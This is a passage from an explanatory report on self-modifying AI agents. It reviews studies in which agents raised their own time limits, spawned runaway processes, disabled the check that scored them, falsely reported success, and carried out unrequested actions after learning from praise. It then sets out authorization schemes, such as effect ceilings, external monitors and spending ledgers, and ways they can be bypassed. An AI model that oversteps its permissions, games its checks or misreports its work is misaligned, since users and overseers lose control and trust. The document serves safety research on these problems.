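An earlier case had more ordinary causes. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that proposes machine learning ideas, writes and runs code to test them, and writes a paper on the results, for less than 15 dollars per paper. The system could freely rewrite its experiment code, but it did not retrain its underlying language model and was not asked to improve its own harness, so it is a borderline case of self-modification.

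Lu and colleagues gave each experiment a time limit. If an experiment ran over, the harness returned the error to the coding assistant, which could fix the code and try again up to four times. Sometimes the system tried to raise the limit instead of making the experiment faster. The researchers write that it "attempted" this, which leaves open whether the longer limit ever took effect.

The system received an error about a time limit. Raising the limit would remove the error as well as writing faster code would, and it would be easier, so the behaviour doesn't require any desire for more computing time. The limit was there to control the researchers' costs, but nothing in the error message required the system to take that into account. An improvement loop that deletes a slow folder check makes a similar mistake.

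In another run, the system changed an experiment to save a copy of the model after every training step, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage. If each copy took 100 megabytes, 10,000 steps would be enough to fill a terabyte. In a third run, the code started the system again from within itself, and processes multiplied until a person stepped in. The extra copies and processes did nothing useful for the experiments, so these runs are examples of carelessness rather than of gathering resources for later.

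The user's loss is the same either way, since a full disk can stop a laptop from working whatever filled it. Limits on storage and the number of processes would have contained both runs without anyone having to work out why they happened. The laptop owner's limit of one process would have stopped the third run at its first extra copy, provided that the operating system, rather than the self-restarting code, enforced it. Lu and colleagues recommend containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage. They also report that the lack of restrictions had some helpful results, which tighter limits may prevent.

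### How often does this happen?

These cases show that AI systems can use resources without being asked, but not how often they do so in ordinary work. Researchers tend to publish a run because something surprising happened in it, and they rarely report how many uneventful runs came before. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour in AI systems, 16 of them told for the first time by the scientists involved. The collection is good evidence that such surprises occur in many kinds of machine learning, but it can't show how often they occur, because each account was included for being surprising.

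Other evidence has the same gap. The audit of harness tampering counted suspicious edits, not resources taken from a user. Several AI laboratories reported in 2026 that their models had attacked outside systems, but Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* notes that many of those models were running without their usual safeguards.

If an agent takes a resource it was not given in one run out of 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it happen even once. A user who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would reach that number in five months. An agent can therefore pass a test of a few hundred runs and still be likely to take such a resource within a year of use at that pace. Testing a self-modifying agent is harder, because the 3,000 runs may be spread over dozens of versions, and a rate measured on one version may not hold for the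 next.

These findings also lack independent confirmation. Dodgson and colleagues have published their code, so others could repeat the disk-space experiment with more lineages. The ROME incident is harder to check, because the evidence is in the developers' own logs. TechRadar reported Irregular's results but did not repeat the tests. Cong Lu and Jeff Clune contributed to both *The AI Scientist* and *AI Finds A Way*, so the later work is not an outside check on the earlier one.

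The biggest gap in the evidence concerns users' own machines. The nearest study is *Agents of Chaos*, in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with assistants that had email and could run commands. It describes 11 cases, including destructive changes to a system and uncontrolled use of resources. According to The Decoder's *An OpenClaw AI agent asked to delete a confidential email*, the six assistants ran on OpenClaw and could rewrite their own configuration files. This makes them close to the products people use, but they ran on isolated virtual machines with their own email accounts, and some of the researchers were deliberately trying to manipulate them.

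It would be hard to collect figures from ordinary users on how often agents exceed their permissions, because the agents' own reports would miss some cases. In one case, a researcher repeatedly told an assistant called Ash to delete a confidential email. Ash had no tool for deleting it, so it reset the whole email program on its machine and reported that the problem was solved. The email was still in the online inbox, and Ash had cut off its own access to it. In several other cases in the study, agents also reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise. Counting how often agents exceed their permissions would therefore require comparing the operating system's records with what each user had allowed.

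## Does self-modification add risk beyond capability?

A capable agent with a command line can exceed its permissions without changing its own code. The laptop agent could read the saved passwords with one command on the day the user installs it, and ROME mined cryptocurrency without rewriting itself. If the danger comes only from what a system can do and what it can reach, users should set limits according to capability and access, whether or not the system rewrites itself.

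A ban on self-modification would not help much either, because a system can build a separate program instead, as Omohundro pointed out. The laptop agent could schedule a nightly script that calls the same model with the same access key but doesn't track what it spends. The agent would be unchanged, but the script would in effect be its successor.

According to Hsiao (2026), in *Lab self-investigations show AI agents improvising past their own guardrails*, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that models under internal testing, with reduced or no safeguards, had broken into outside organisations' live systems. Breaking into a server takes skill and a network connection, and a model that doesn't modify itself can have both.

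If capability and access explain all of the danger, as this objection holds, an agent that adapts while keeping the same tools should overstep its limits more often only to the extent that it has become more capable. Researchers can test this by comparing the same agent before and after it adapts.

### The same agent before and after

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, made such comparisons for changes to an agent's model, memory and workflow. For changes to the model, they examined systems that train on tasks they generate themselves, such as Absolute-Zero, in which a single model writes coding problems and then solves them. All the models that had trained on their own data did worse on safety tests afterwards. Two Absolute-Zero models, tested every ten steps over 200 steps of training, became gradually less safe. A computer-use agent refused harmful instructions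 and avoided phishing sites before it was trained on its own failures, but did neither afterwards.

Shao and colleagues tested memory and workflow on a benchmark of requests for harmful code. In the memory test, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and saved the strategies it learned. In the workflow test, AFlow used 20 iterations to search for a better way to organise calls to Qwen2.5-72B on short programming problems. Neither process changed the model's weights. The last column shows results after the researchers added a line to the prompt asking for independent judgement (memory) or attention to safety (workflow).

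| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with the added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced the harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The workflow result may have arisen simply because the new workflow asked the model for three answers and tended to select a more detailed one. If each attempt independently had a 36.3% chance of refusal, all three would be refusals only 4.8% of the time, which is close to the measured 5.6%. Three attempts at the same request are rarely independent, so this is probably not the whole explanation. But it shows that a loop can make a system less safe without making the model less cautious.

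Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, along with the cases' ratings. Without the records, none of the models gave an unsafe answer. With them, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied highly rated actions in more than 60% of cases, even when those actions harmed the customer or the business. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the test shows the effect of a misleading memory but not how often an agent would create one.

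In a smaller test, a customer-service agent built its own memory over 100 rounds. It behaved safely until about round 60, so a user who checked it at round 50 would have seen nothing wrong. Shortly before round 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

The tool tests are weaker evidence about self-modification. Eight models created a tool for one task and reused it for a similar task where security mattered, and an average of 65.5% of cases ended unsafely. Shao and colleagues did not run the same tasks with agents that discard their tools, and those agents might write equally flawed scripts each time.

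Saved experience makes an agent's prompt longer, and long prompts can make language models less reliable. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked whether length alone could explain why agents become less safe as they gain experience. They let agents collect experience only from harmless tasks and then tested them on harmful ones. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. On harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o's compliance rate rose from 37% to 51%, but it was 38% when the researchers replaced the saved experience with equally long, uninformative instructions. The other models in this control also stayed within about three percentage points of their original rates, so the content of the experience caused most of the change.

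Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had switched from a safe response to an unsafe one. In some, the saved experience had mainly corrected the format of the agent's output, so the agent could now complete a harmful task it had previously failed at. These made up as much as 17% of the browser cases and 18% to 39% of the household-robot cases, depending on the model, and the capability objection explains them well. In most of the others, the saved experience described how to carry out tasks but never when to decline them, and the agent acted where it had previously refused. Adding examples of refusals to the memory reduced the harm but also made the agent refuse more harmless requests.

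### Praise for doing what the user asked

In those experiments, someone asked the agent to do something harmful. The laptop owner worries instead that the agent will do more than they asked. *Appreciation Teaches Unauthorized Execution* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with OpenClaw on five tasks involving files, email and Slack.

During the adaptation phase, a simulated user asked the agent to read a text, report on it and complete the task it described, such as creating a file or adding a colleague to a channel. The user praised the agent once it had done everything, and otherwise pointed out what was missing. In the test phase, the agent read new texts that also contained a task, but the user asked only for the report. The task now came from a third party without the user's authorisation. A program checked whether the file existed or the colleague had joined, so the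 results did not depend on the agent's claims.

The agent learned from the feedback through either reinforcement learning or skill learning. In reinforcement learning, 64 updates changed the model's weights. In skill learning, the weights stayed fixed, and another model, GPT-5.2, wrote skills based on 12 conversations. The researchers tested each agent before and after learning, and only the weights or the skills differed between the two tests. The table gives averages over the five tasks. The figures for requested tasks come from the texts used for adaptation, and those for unrequested tasks come from new texts.

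| What changed | Model | Did the task when asked: before | After | Did it when not asked: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Qwen3.8-27B | 98.5% | 99.6% | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Weights | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.0% | 81.1% | 7.2% | 46.5% |
| Weights | Inkling-Small | 98.8% | 97.6% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
| Skills | Qwen3.8-27B | 99.4% | 100% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Skills | GPT-OSS-120B | 90.0% | 100% | 4.7% | 53.5% |
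| Skills | GPT-OSS-20B | 82.2% | 95.6% | 11.0% | 38.5% |
| Skills | Inkling-Small | 98.9% | 98.9% | 2.2% | 16.2% |

Greater capability cannot explain most of these increases. Before adaptation, Qwen3.8-27B could do nearly all the tasks when asked and did almost none of them unasked. Adaptation hardly changed its ability to do the tasks but made it far more likely to do them without permission. With new weights, GPT-OSS-120B became worse at completing requested tasks while carrying out many more unrequested ones.

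The researchers investigated the cause with Qwen3.8-27B and the file-creation task, varying the conversations from which the agent learned its skills.

| Conversations used for adaptation | Unrequested files created |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 12 with praise for completing the requested task | 35.8% |
| The same 12 requests, with criticism for completing the task | 0% |
| 12 with praise for reading a text that contained no task | 0% |
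| 12 with praise for the requested task, plus 12 readings of texts with no task | 35.0% |
| 12 with praise for the requested task, plus 12 with praise for leaving an unrequested task alone | 5.8% |

In the second row, the user had authorised every task, so the agent could not learn from the feedback that authorisation mattered. Reading ordinary texts didn't correct the mistake, because they contained no task to leave alone. Only the conversations in the last row included both tasks to carry out and tasks to leave alone. One skill written for GPT-OSS-120B was to carry out each instruction found in a file exactly once, with no mention of the user's permission.

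Unrequested actions increased in 23 of the 35 combinations of model, task and learning method. In the main experiment, however, Qwen3.8-27B created no unrequested files after learning skills, because those skills included checking where an instruction came from and asking the user. The same kind of feedback can make an agent more careful or more careless, depending on what skills the skill-writing model writes from it.

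An improvement loop that scores only task performance could easily keep a version that takes unauthorized actions. On one email task, GPT-OSS-20B delivered the requested summary 97.5% of the time after skill learning, up from 44.2%, but it also added a colleague to a channel without permission in 62.5% of conversations.

Wang and colleagues then tried a standard defence, which marks text from outside sources and tells the agent to act on it only with the user's authorisation. In two adapted agents, the defence reduced the share of tests in which they created unrequested files from 95% to 37.5% and from 97.5% to 47.5%. The original agents created no such files with or without it.

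The experiment differs from everyday use. The simulated user always asked for the task in the text, whereas a real user would give more varied instructions, and the researchers did not follow agents over months. Harm also requires someone to put a suitable instruction where the agent will read it. The comparison shows that learning from legitimate work can make an agent less careful about permission, but we can't use the percentages to predict how often a given assistant will overstep.

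### Automated researchers that made models safer

An improvement loop can also make a system safer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 that searched for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other models. For each of ten failures, including deception, power seeking and revealing private information, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained a small open-weights model for about 30 minutes and received a score based on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents shared their results, and each new attempt could build on earlier ones.

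The agents reduced all ten failures. For each one, their top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the methods largely preserved performance in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions.

The comparison with human researchers is less conclusive. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, and the ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But each person had at most eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Scores are noisy, so the highest of 150 probably overstates how good the method is. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison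 and see the agents as a source of promising methods for people to refine.

The design of the loop probably matters more than who proposed the methods. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent raised its safety score by disabling the check that produced it. Chen and colleagues used a separate evaluator, blocked the agents' access to the unseen benchmark through the operating system, and had a monitor read each method's code before training. They still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. An automated monitor caught these 39 cases and may have missed others, but none of them was the method reported for any failure.

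Most of this work was one model training another, so it is only indirect evidence about self-modification. In an early trial that came closer to a model building its successor, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The audit covered only the ten chosen failures, so it does not show that the two models were almost equally safe overall.

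A loop can improve only the kinds of safety that somebody has measured. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) warns that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, which would leave developers confident in an unsafe system. Chen and colleagues chose failures with established benchmarks partly to avoid this problem. No such benchmark exists for staying within a user's permissions, because permissions differ from one machine to the next.

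### Capability, lasting errors and outdated approval

Self-modification might add risk by making a system more capable, by making its mistakes last, or by replacing the version the user approved. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others.

Self-modification can clearly increase capability. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could update their instructions, memory or tools with otherwise identical agents that could not. The updating agents completed 47.2% of 720 later tasks, and the fixed agents completed 35.7%. A user who installs a stronger model gets a similar increase without self-modification, so the objection holds here. But there is little evidence that such gains account for most of the overreach. They explain the cases in which saved experience helped an agent format its output, but not those in which the agent became more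 likely to carry out tasks it could already do.

The evidence is strongest for lasting errors. Shao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each found that an agent could learn something useful in one setting and later apply it where it caused harm. In one example from Das and colleagues, an agent wrote a tool that removed private details from documents only on request, when it should have done so by default. Each later use of the tool could repeat the mistake. A small chance of such an error at each edit also adds up over many edits. The retraining that Irregular observed removed a deliberate restriction along with the unwanted refusals.

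The harm from a bad skill depends on what the skill contains, so it would be the same if a person wrote that skill into a fixed agent. But a self-modifying agent can add skills every day without anyone reading them, which gives it many more opportunities to acquire a bad one.

The risk added by self-modification varies greatly between experiments. Das and colleagues recorded 1,105 safety failures in 3,435 attempts by updating agents and 833 in the same number by fixed agents, so about three quarters of the failures would be expected without updating. The remaining quarter may overstate the added risk in ordinary use, because the researchers' software revised the tasks to find ones where only the updating agent failed. Their more striking result, failures in 43.9% of 720 tests against none for the fixed agents, comes from cases selected in this way. In contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's rate of unrequested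 actions rose from 4.7% to 53.5% after it learned skills, so about nine tenths of the final rate came with adaptation. Self-modification may add the most risk to agents that behaved well to begin with.

The experiments support only part of the argument about outdated approval. Before adaptation, Qwen3.8-27B ignored every unrequested instruction in one of the chat tasks, but it followed 77.5% of them after its weights changed and 40% after it learned skills. A user who relied on the original test would have been badly misinformed. Wang and colleagues conclude that a check before deployment doesn't establish that an agent will stay robust. None of the researchers asked real users what they thought they had approved, or whether they would have accepted the later version.

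An outdated approval does no harm by itself, and the new version may even be safer than the one the user approved, as the models in Chen and colleagues' experiments were. It becomes dangerous when the new version has an error or ability that the user would have wanted to restrict. Approval of a fixed agent can also become outdated, for example when a provider replaces the model behind it, but then a person chose the change and can tell the user.

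## How much authority should a new version inherit?

A new version of a self-modifying agent normally starts with the old version's permissions. On the laptop, it can edit the same folder and spend what remains of the 20 dollars, although the owner approved a different program. The owner could cancel all permissions after every edit, but this would stop the agent each time it improved. Alternatively, the owner could let every version keep all of them, however much the program had changed. Two papers from 2026 explore rules between these extremes.

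### Least privilege for a program that changes

Part of the answer is the principle of least privilege. As Saltzer and Schroeder describe it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), every program and user should have only the privileges they need for the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to trace, because fewer programs hold any given privilege. Security courses still use the paper's eight design principles, as Levchenko (2017) does in *Principles*.

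Another principle on that list, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because somebody then has to update the remembered result whenever the authority changes. With a self-modifying agent, a remembered approval can also go out of date when the program changes, even if its authority stays the same.

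*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how the authority that a task needs can change along with the agent. If the laptop agent replaces its local test script with one that reports the results to a remote service, it now needs network access. If it replaces an online check with a local one, it no longer needs its old network permission. It may also need a different kind of access, such as to an outside service instead of a saved password.

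The permissions an agent needs can change even if the agent does not. An agent that has finished testing its code and is about to publish it needs permission to change a remote server, although its model, harness and tools are the same as before. Self-modification is therefore only one reason to review an agent's permissions. A new version may also need the same permissions as the old one but use them worse, as GPT-OSS-120B did after it learned skills from praise.

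### An effect ceiling and a list of permitted changes

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user fixes three things when issuing a grant:

- The effect ceiling, B, is the set of all effects that the system may ever have under the grant.
- The initial active authority, P_0, is the part of B that the system may use at the start.
- The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

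A monitor, which is a separate program that the agent can't alter, checks each action before it takes effect. It also calculates the active authority at each time t:

P_t = P_t(proposed) ∩ B

The symbol ∩ keeps only the effects that are in both sets. Suppose the owner's ceiling, B, allows the agent to read the project folder, edit it and call the model, and the agent starts with permission only to read the folder and call the model. After finding a fault, it requests permission to read, edit, call the model and open the saved passwords. B does not include opening the passwords, so the intersection removes that permission, and the agent can gain at most the right to edit.

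The agent can give up authority at any time. To gain authority or exchange one permission for another, it must provide the kind of evidence the grant specifies, such as a series of passed tests. Only a new grant from the user can replace B.

The transition envelope works separately from the ceiling. Suppose the owner allows changes to prompts and memory but not to the underlying model. If the agent switches to another company's model, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if the new version would have stayed within B. Zhang and Zhang distinguish six kinds of change that may call for such a decision. The laptop examples are invented.

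| What changes | Example on the laptop | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| The system's control | A new harness, model or standing instruction | Continue only if the envelope allows this kind of change |
| Its tools and access | A tool that can use the network | Recalculate the active authority, or ask for a specific grant |
| Delegation | The agent starts a helper | Give the helper less authority, tied to its part of the task |
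| The stage of the task | The agent moves from testing code to publishing it | Require a separate permission for the new stage |
| The source of its instructions | Text from a web page becomes part of its memory | Record the source, and review before serious actions |
| Enforcement | The log or the approval settings change | Refuse unless the change comes from outside the agent |

These kinds overlap, and not every change needs a new approval. A note the agent saves as a rule for all later work probably matters, while one that helps with a single answer may not. The monitor also has to detect the change, which is difficult if a provider replaces the model behind its service without announcing it.

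### Why rewriting cannot raise the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that self-modification cannot extend an agent's effects beyond the user's ceiling, which they call non-amplification. For an action a in state S_t, which includes the agent's current code, memory and tools, they compare four sets:

- Eff(S_t, a) contains the protected effects that the action really has. An effect is protected if the grant is meant to control it, such as changing a file or sending data.
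- Req(a) contains the effects that the monitor has identified for the action before allowing it.
- P_t is the active authority.
- B is the effect ceiling.

The proof needs four assumptions. Every protected effect must pass through the monitor. The monitor's description must leave nothing out, so that Eff(S_t, a) is always part of Req(a). All active authority, including any that the agent passes to a helper, must lie within a ceiling that the user issued. Finally, the monitor must be outside the agent's control. The result then follows from a chain in which ⊆ means "is contained in":

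Eff(S_t, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P_t ⊆ B

The first link is the assumption that descriptions are accurate. The second holds because the monitor blocks any action whose identified effects go beyond P_t. The third holds because the monitor has intersected P_t with B. The chain covers every protected effect because they all pass through the monitor.

The proof does not depend on the number of self-modifications. A check that meets the four assumptions is as strong after 80 edits as after one, whereas a folder check inside the harness becomes less likely to survive with every edit. But the first link contains S_t, so it has to hold again for every version. If a rewritten tool sends data over the network and its predecessor did not, the same command has an extra effect, and a previously complete description of the command is now incomplete.

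Amounts need a separate limit, because a set can include "call the model" but doesn't record how many dollars have been spent. Zhang and Zhang attach a budget to the grant, and the monitor checks it along with the effects. The laptop owner's 20-dollar limit applies alongside B and is just as fixed.

### Good performance can release authority but not raise the ceiling

It seems reasonable to give an agent more freedom after it has worked well for a month, and Zhang and Zhang accept this as long as the agent's permissions stay below the ceiling. For example, an agent that has passed its tests for a week might gain the right to edit files it could previously only read, provided that the owner included editing in B from the start.

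Raising the limit on a new version's authority based on the same evidence would be a mistake, because that evidence measures competence, not respect for permissions. GPT-OSS-120B got better at requested tasks while it was learning to carry out unrequested ones, so a rule that rewarded task success with more authority would have expanded its authority just as it began to overstep. The agent also often produces the evidence itself, since it runs the tests, writes the logs and may be able to edit both. One agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine reached the top score by disabling the check that produced the score.

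Some guides to managing AI agents recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in steps as the agent earns it. Zhang and Zhang show that if the agent can produce all the evidence required for every step, the user's guarantee is only as strong as the top step allows, even while the agent is still on the first. An owner who would not accept the top step today should not let the agent advance to it automatically.

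A compromised agent can be held below its ceiling if some of the evidence for granting permissions must come from outside the agent, such as an independent audit, the owner's signature or the passing of a fixed date. For example, if the ceiling includes publishing code but the owner must sign first, the agent can't publish until the owner signs, however many tests it passes. Without such a condition, staged permissions can still reduce accidents by an honest agent, but they don't keep a compromised one below the ceiling.

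Active authority also tends to grow over time. A successful test stays on record, so the agent can keep proposing everything it has ever qualified for. Zhang and Zhang suggest dropping any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This brings the agent closer to least privilege in normal operation, but it doesn't lower the upper bound on its authority, because the agent can earn the permission back the same way it did before.

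The owner can raise a fixed ceiling after seeing evidence that a system has become more reliable, so the ceiling is less unfair to such a system than it may look. It only prevents the system's authority from growing without the owner's approval.

### When one agent becomes two

The ceiling limits what each version may do, but an agent can also split into several versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps many variants in an archive. Zhang and Zhang leave open how to limit a whole population of versions. Zhu and Wang (2026) address this in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* by keeping a ledger outside every version of the agent. The ledger records each version's parent, permissions and spending, and a separate check reads it before any protected action.

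If the laptop agent has spent 5 of its 20 dollars when it splits into two successors, how much they can spend depends on how the grant passes to them.

| How the grant passes on | First successor | Second successor | Most that all versions can spend, including the first 5 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gets a copy of the original grant | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Each gets a copy of what remains | 15 | 15 | 35 |
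| They divide what remains | 9 | 6 | 20 |

In the second row, the two successors can spend 30 dollars between them, although only 15 remained. Checking each successor separately would not reveal this, since neither has more than its parent had. The excess grows with every split. After two more rounds of splitting with nothing spent, eight versions would hold 15 dollars each, or 120 in total.

Zhu and Wang call their alternative conservation. A split divides the remaining authority and creates none, so the following always holds:

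amount already spent + amounts left to all active versions ≤ amount granted

For the third row, this gives 5 + 9 + 6 = 20. If the first successor then spends 4 dollars and splits again, its successors share the remaining 5, and the sum is still 9 + 5 + 6 = 20. The same reasoning applies however often the agent splits.

Permissions without a price need a similar rule. The owner allowed only one process, so two successors that each run one at the same time would exceed the limit. Under conservation, one of them has to stay idle unless the owner allows a second process. Zhu and Wang's prototype is stricter and lets only one active version hold each named permission, so only one successor could receive the right to edit the project folder. To give both successors something to do, the owner could divide that right beforehand into a right to edit the code and a right to edit the documentation.

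The old version must also lose its authority at the moment the new ones gain theirs. If the software did this in two steps, a crash in between could leave the old and new versions spending at the same time, or no version able to work. Zhu and Wang therefore record the handover as one indivisible change to the ledger.

### Restoring an old version

A user who can go back to an earlier version has a good defence against a bad edit, but the restored version should not get its old budget back. Suppose a version spends 5 dollars of a 20-dollar budget, and its successor spends 12 of the remaining 15 before turning out to be faulty. If the user restores the earlier version from a backup that records 15 dollars left, total spending could reach 5 + 12 + 15, or 32 dollars. An agent that could trigger the restoration itself could repeat this without limit.

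In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the restored program counts as a new version with a new number, even if its code is identical to the old version's. The ledger still shows 17 dollars spent, so the program has 3 left. It also needs a new approval rather than the old version's. This could delay an emergency repair, so the owner would want a reviewer outside the agent that can approve a known version quickly.

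Under the ledger's rules, if the owner revokes an earlier version's authority, every version that depends on that authority loses its own at the next check, even if it was offline at the time. Restoring the old code doesn't undo the withdrawal. An agent can continue only under a new grant that doesn't derive from the revoked one.

An approval can also outlast the conditions under which the user gave it. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading order that waits in a queue after approval. Before the order goes out, new evidence leads the system to lower the agent's trading limit. A check made only at approval would let the order through, so Shajari's design numbers each state of the agent's authority and rejects any order that carries an old number. The same problem arises on the laptop if the old version has queued a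 batch of model calls when its successor takes over. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading.

### Why a successor may not approve itself

Zhu and Wang require someone the proposer doesn't control to approve every successor. They judge independence by who controls the approver, not by its name. If the laptop agent writes three review programs and all three approve its new harness, the owner still has no independent approval, because the agent could have written them to agree.

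MOSS would not currently meet this standard, because the agent runs the command that records the user's consent. It would if the user had to confirm on their phone, through an app the agent cannot operate.

An independent reviewer can still be wrong. Two language models controlled by different companies could overlook the same fault, particularly if they were trained on similar data. Zhu and Wang's ledger can show that an outsider approved a particular version, but not that the outsider examined it properly.

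### What Zhu and Wang tested

The protocol was tested on 32 cases whose correct verdicts had been fixed in advance, 14 to allow and 18 to refuse. In 24 of them, an agent changed one of six parts, such as its code, model or memory rules. Each change was a harmless rewrite, a reduction in authority, or an attempt to gain authority or weaken the controls. The other eight were two legitimate successions and six attacks, in which an agent, for example, split itself to multiply its budget, restored an old version to reuse its approval, or approved itself.

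They also applied simplified versions of four other rules to the same cases.

| Rule | Correct verdicts out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the grant as long as the session lasts | 14 | Allows all 18 violations |
| Cancel the grant after any change | 18 | Refuses all 14 legitimate changes |
| Withdraw permissions along the path by which agents passed them on | 23 | Misses nine violations, including some involving splits and restored versions |
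| Check each version separately against a fixed ceiling | 29 | Misses the copied budget and two violations involving inherited authority |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | 32 | None |

The scores show gaps in the other rules, but the comparison is not fair because the researchers chose cases to bring out the violations their protocol prevents. The scores also don't measure how often an agent would attempt these violations in ordinary use. The separate check against a ceiling is close to Zhang and Zhang's approach, and its three errors concern what their model leaves open.

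In another test, after an agent had used 90 of its 100 tokens (units of text that a model processes), its successor could use only the remaining 10. To test crash recovery, the researchers stopped the software at 16 points during a handover. It always recovered to a complete state, with the old version in charge 12 times and the new one four times.

Two further tests used existing systems that create modified copies of themselves. In one, the Darwin Gödel Machine's editing tool made a change that the researchers had written, and the altered copy started in a new process. The protocol activated the copy and rejected the old version. The researchers did not run the system's full improvement loop, so the test doesn't show how well the protocol would work with dozens of edits chosen by an agent. The prototype also doesn't verify the identity of the program or person that contacts it, so in real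 use its ledger might accept an approval from an agent posing as the reviewer.

### Where the guarantee stops

Both sets of proofs assume that no protected effect escapes the check. Zhang and Zhang construct a case in which the monitor works correctly and the limit still fails. A user lets an agent read and edit some code and run tests, but not use the network. The harness then loads a new network service without notifying the monitor, and the agent sets up the tests to send their output to that service. The monitor approves the test run because the grant allows it. The data leaves the machine, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

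Even without such a trick, it is hard to describe accurately what running tests will do. Tests are programs, a coding agent writes many of them itself, and a test can open any file that its user account can open. No procedure can predict the effects of every program, so the monitor has to either assume the worst about commands it can't analyse, which is safe but also blocks legitimate work, or run them where the operating system blocks everything outside the grant.

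In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found two main gaps in current methods: enforcement at the moment an agent acts, and limits on what many separately permitted actions can do together. If an agent may read customer records for one task and send messages for another, each action is within its authority, but together they could leak the records. Zhang and Zhang's theorem limits individual effects but does not track information passing between them. Permitted changes can also combine. Installing a software package and editing a settings file may each be on the list of allowed changes, but together they might open a network connection.

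The theorem also does not show that a permitted action serves the user. The laptop agent could delete every file in the project folder and spend 20 dollars on pointless model calls without exceeding its ceiling. The monitor can check mechanically whether a file is in the folder, but whether deleting it helps the user depends on what the user wants. Zhang and Zhang allow for a separate component that judges this and leave open how to build it. An owner should therefore set the ceiling so that they could accept the worst the agent could do within it, and keep a backup of the project folder where the agent can't reach it.

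### The cost of asking the user

A low limit on the agent's authority prevents more harm but interrupts more work, because the agent must stop and ask each time it needs something outside the grant. People who see too many requests may start to approve them without reading, which is known as approval fatigue. Saltzer and Schroeder used "prescript" for a rule that gives a person the chance to judge whether access is needed before it happens. A person who approves without reading skips that judgement, even though the request still delays the work.

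Zhang and Zhang cite earlier work on this problem but do not measure it. They propose a study that would count how often users have to approve something again and how often the monitor suspends a grant after a harmless change. The experiment with OpenClaw's approval queue did not measure these either. Until someone runs the proposed study, the best balance between safety and interruption is a matter of judgement.

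The narrowest grant of authority may not be the safest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow grant leads to 40 requests a day, and the owner reads one in five and approves the rest unread. Even if the owner refuses every harmful request they read, eight in ten harmful requests go through. A broader grant cuts the number of requests to four a day, and the owner reads four in five. But it also allows three in ten of the harmful actions without a request. The owner approves a fifth of the other seven unread, or 1.4 on average, so 4.4 in ten harmful actions go through. With these figures, the narrow grant is safer only if the owner reads more than 56% of its requests.

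The comparison depends on which actions the broader grant covers. If the owner can undo them all from a backup, the three harmful ones do little damage. But if they include sending files over the network, a single harmful one could be worse than all the interruptions. The owner would do better to include frequent, reversible actions in the ceiling and have the system request permission only for rare actions that can't be undone.

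The list of permitted changes involves a similar choice. If any change cancels the grant, an improvement loop that runs for 80 rounds and keeps every edit needs 80 new approvals. Allowing changes to memory and skills would avoid most of these approvals, but those changes made some agents act without permission in the experiments with praise. A strict ceiling makes allowing them less risky, because a badly learned skill can still do only what the grant allows.

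## How do today's systems and published rules limit what may be touched?

Anyone who builds a self-modifying agent has to decide which files, accounts and money it can reach. Three systems from 2026 set these limits in very different ways.

The Mendel Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own source code. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine but can compare several earlier attempts before an edit instead of studying a single failure. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that the best version from a run with 24 self-modifications solved 93.2% of 60 programming tasks, up from 50.8%. The run took about 40 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors.

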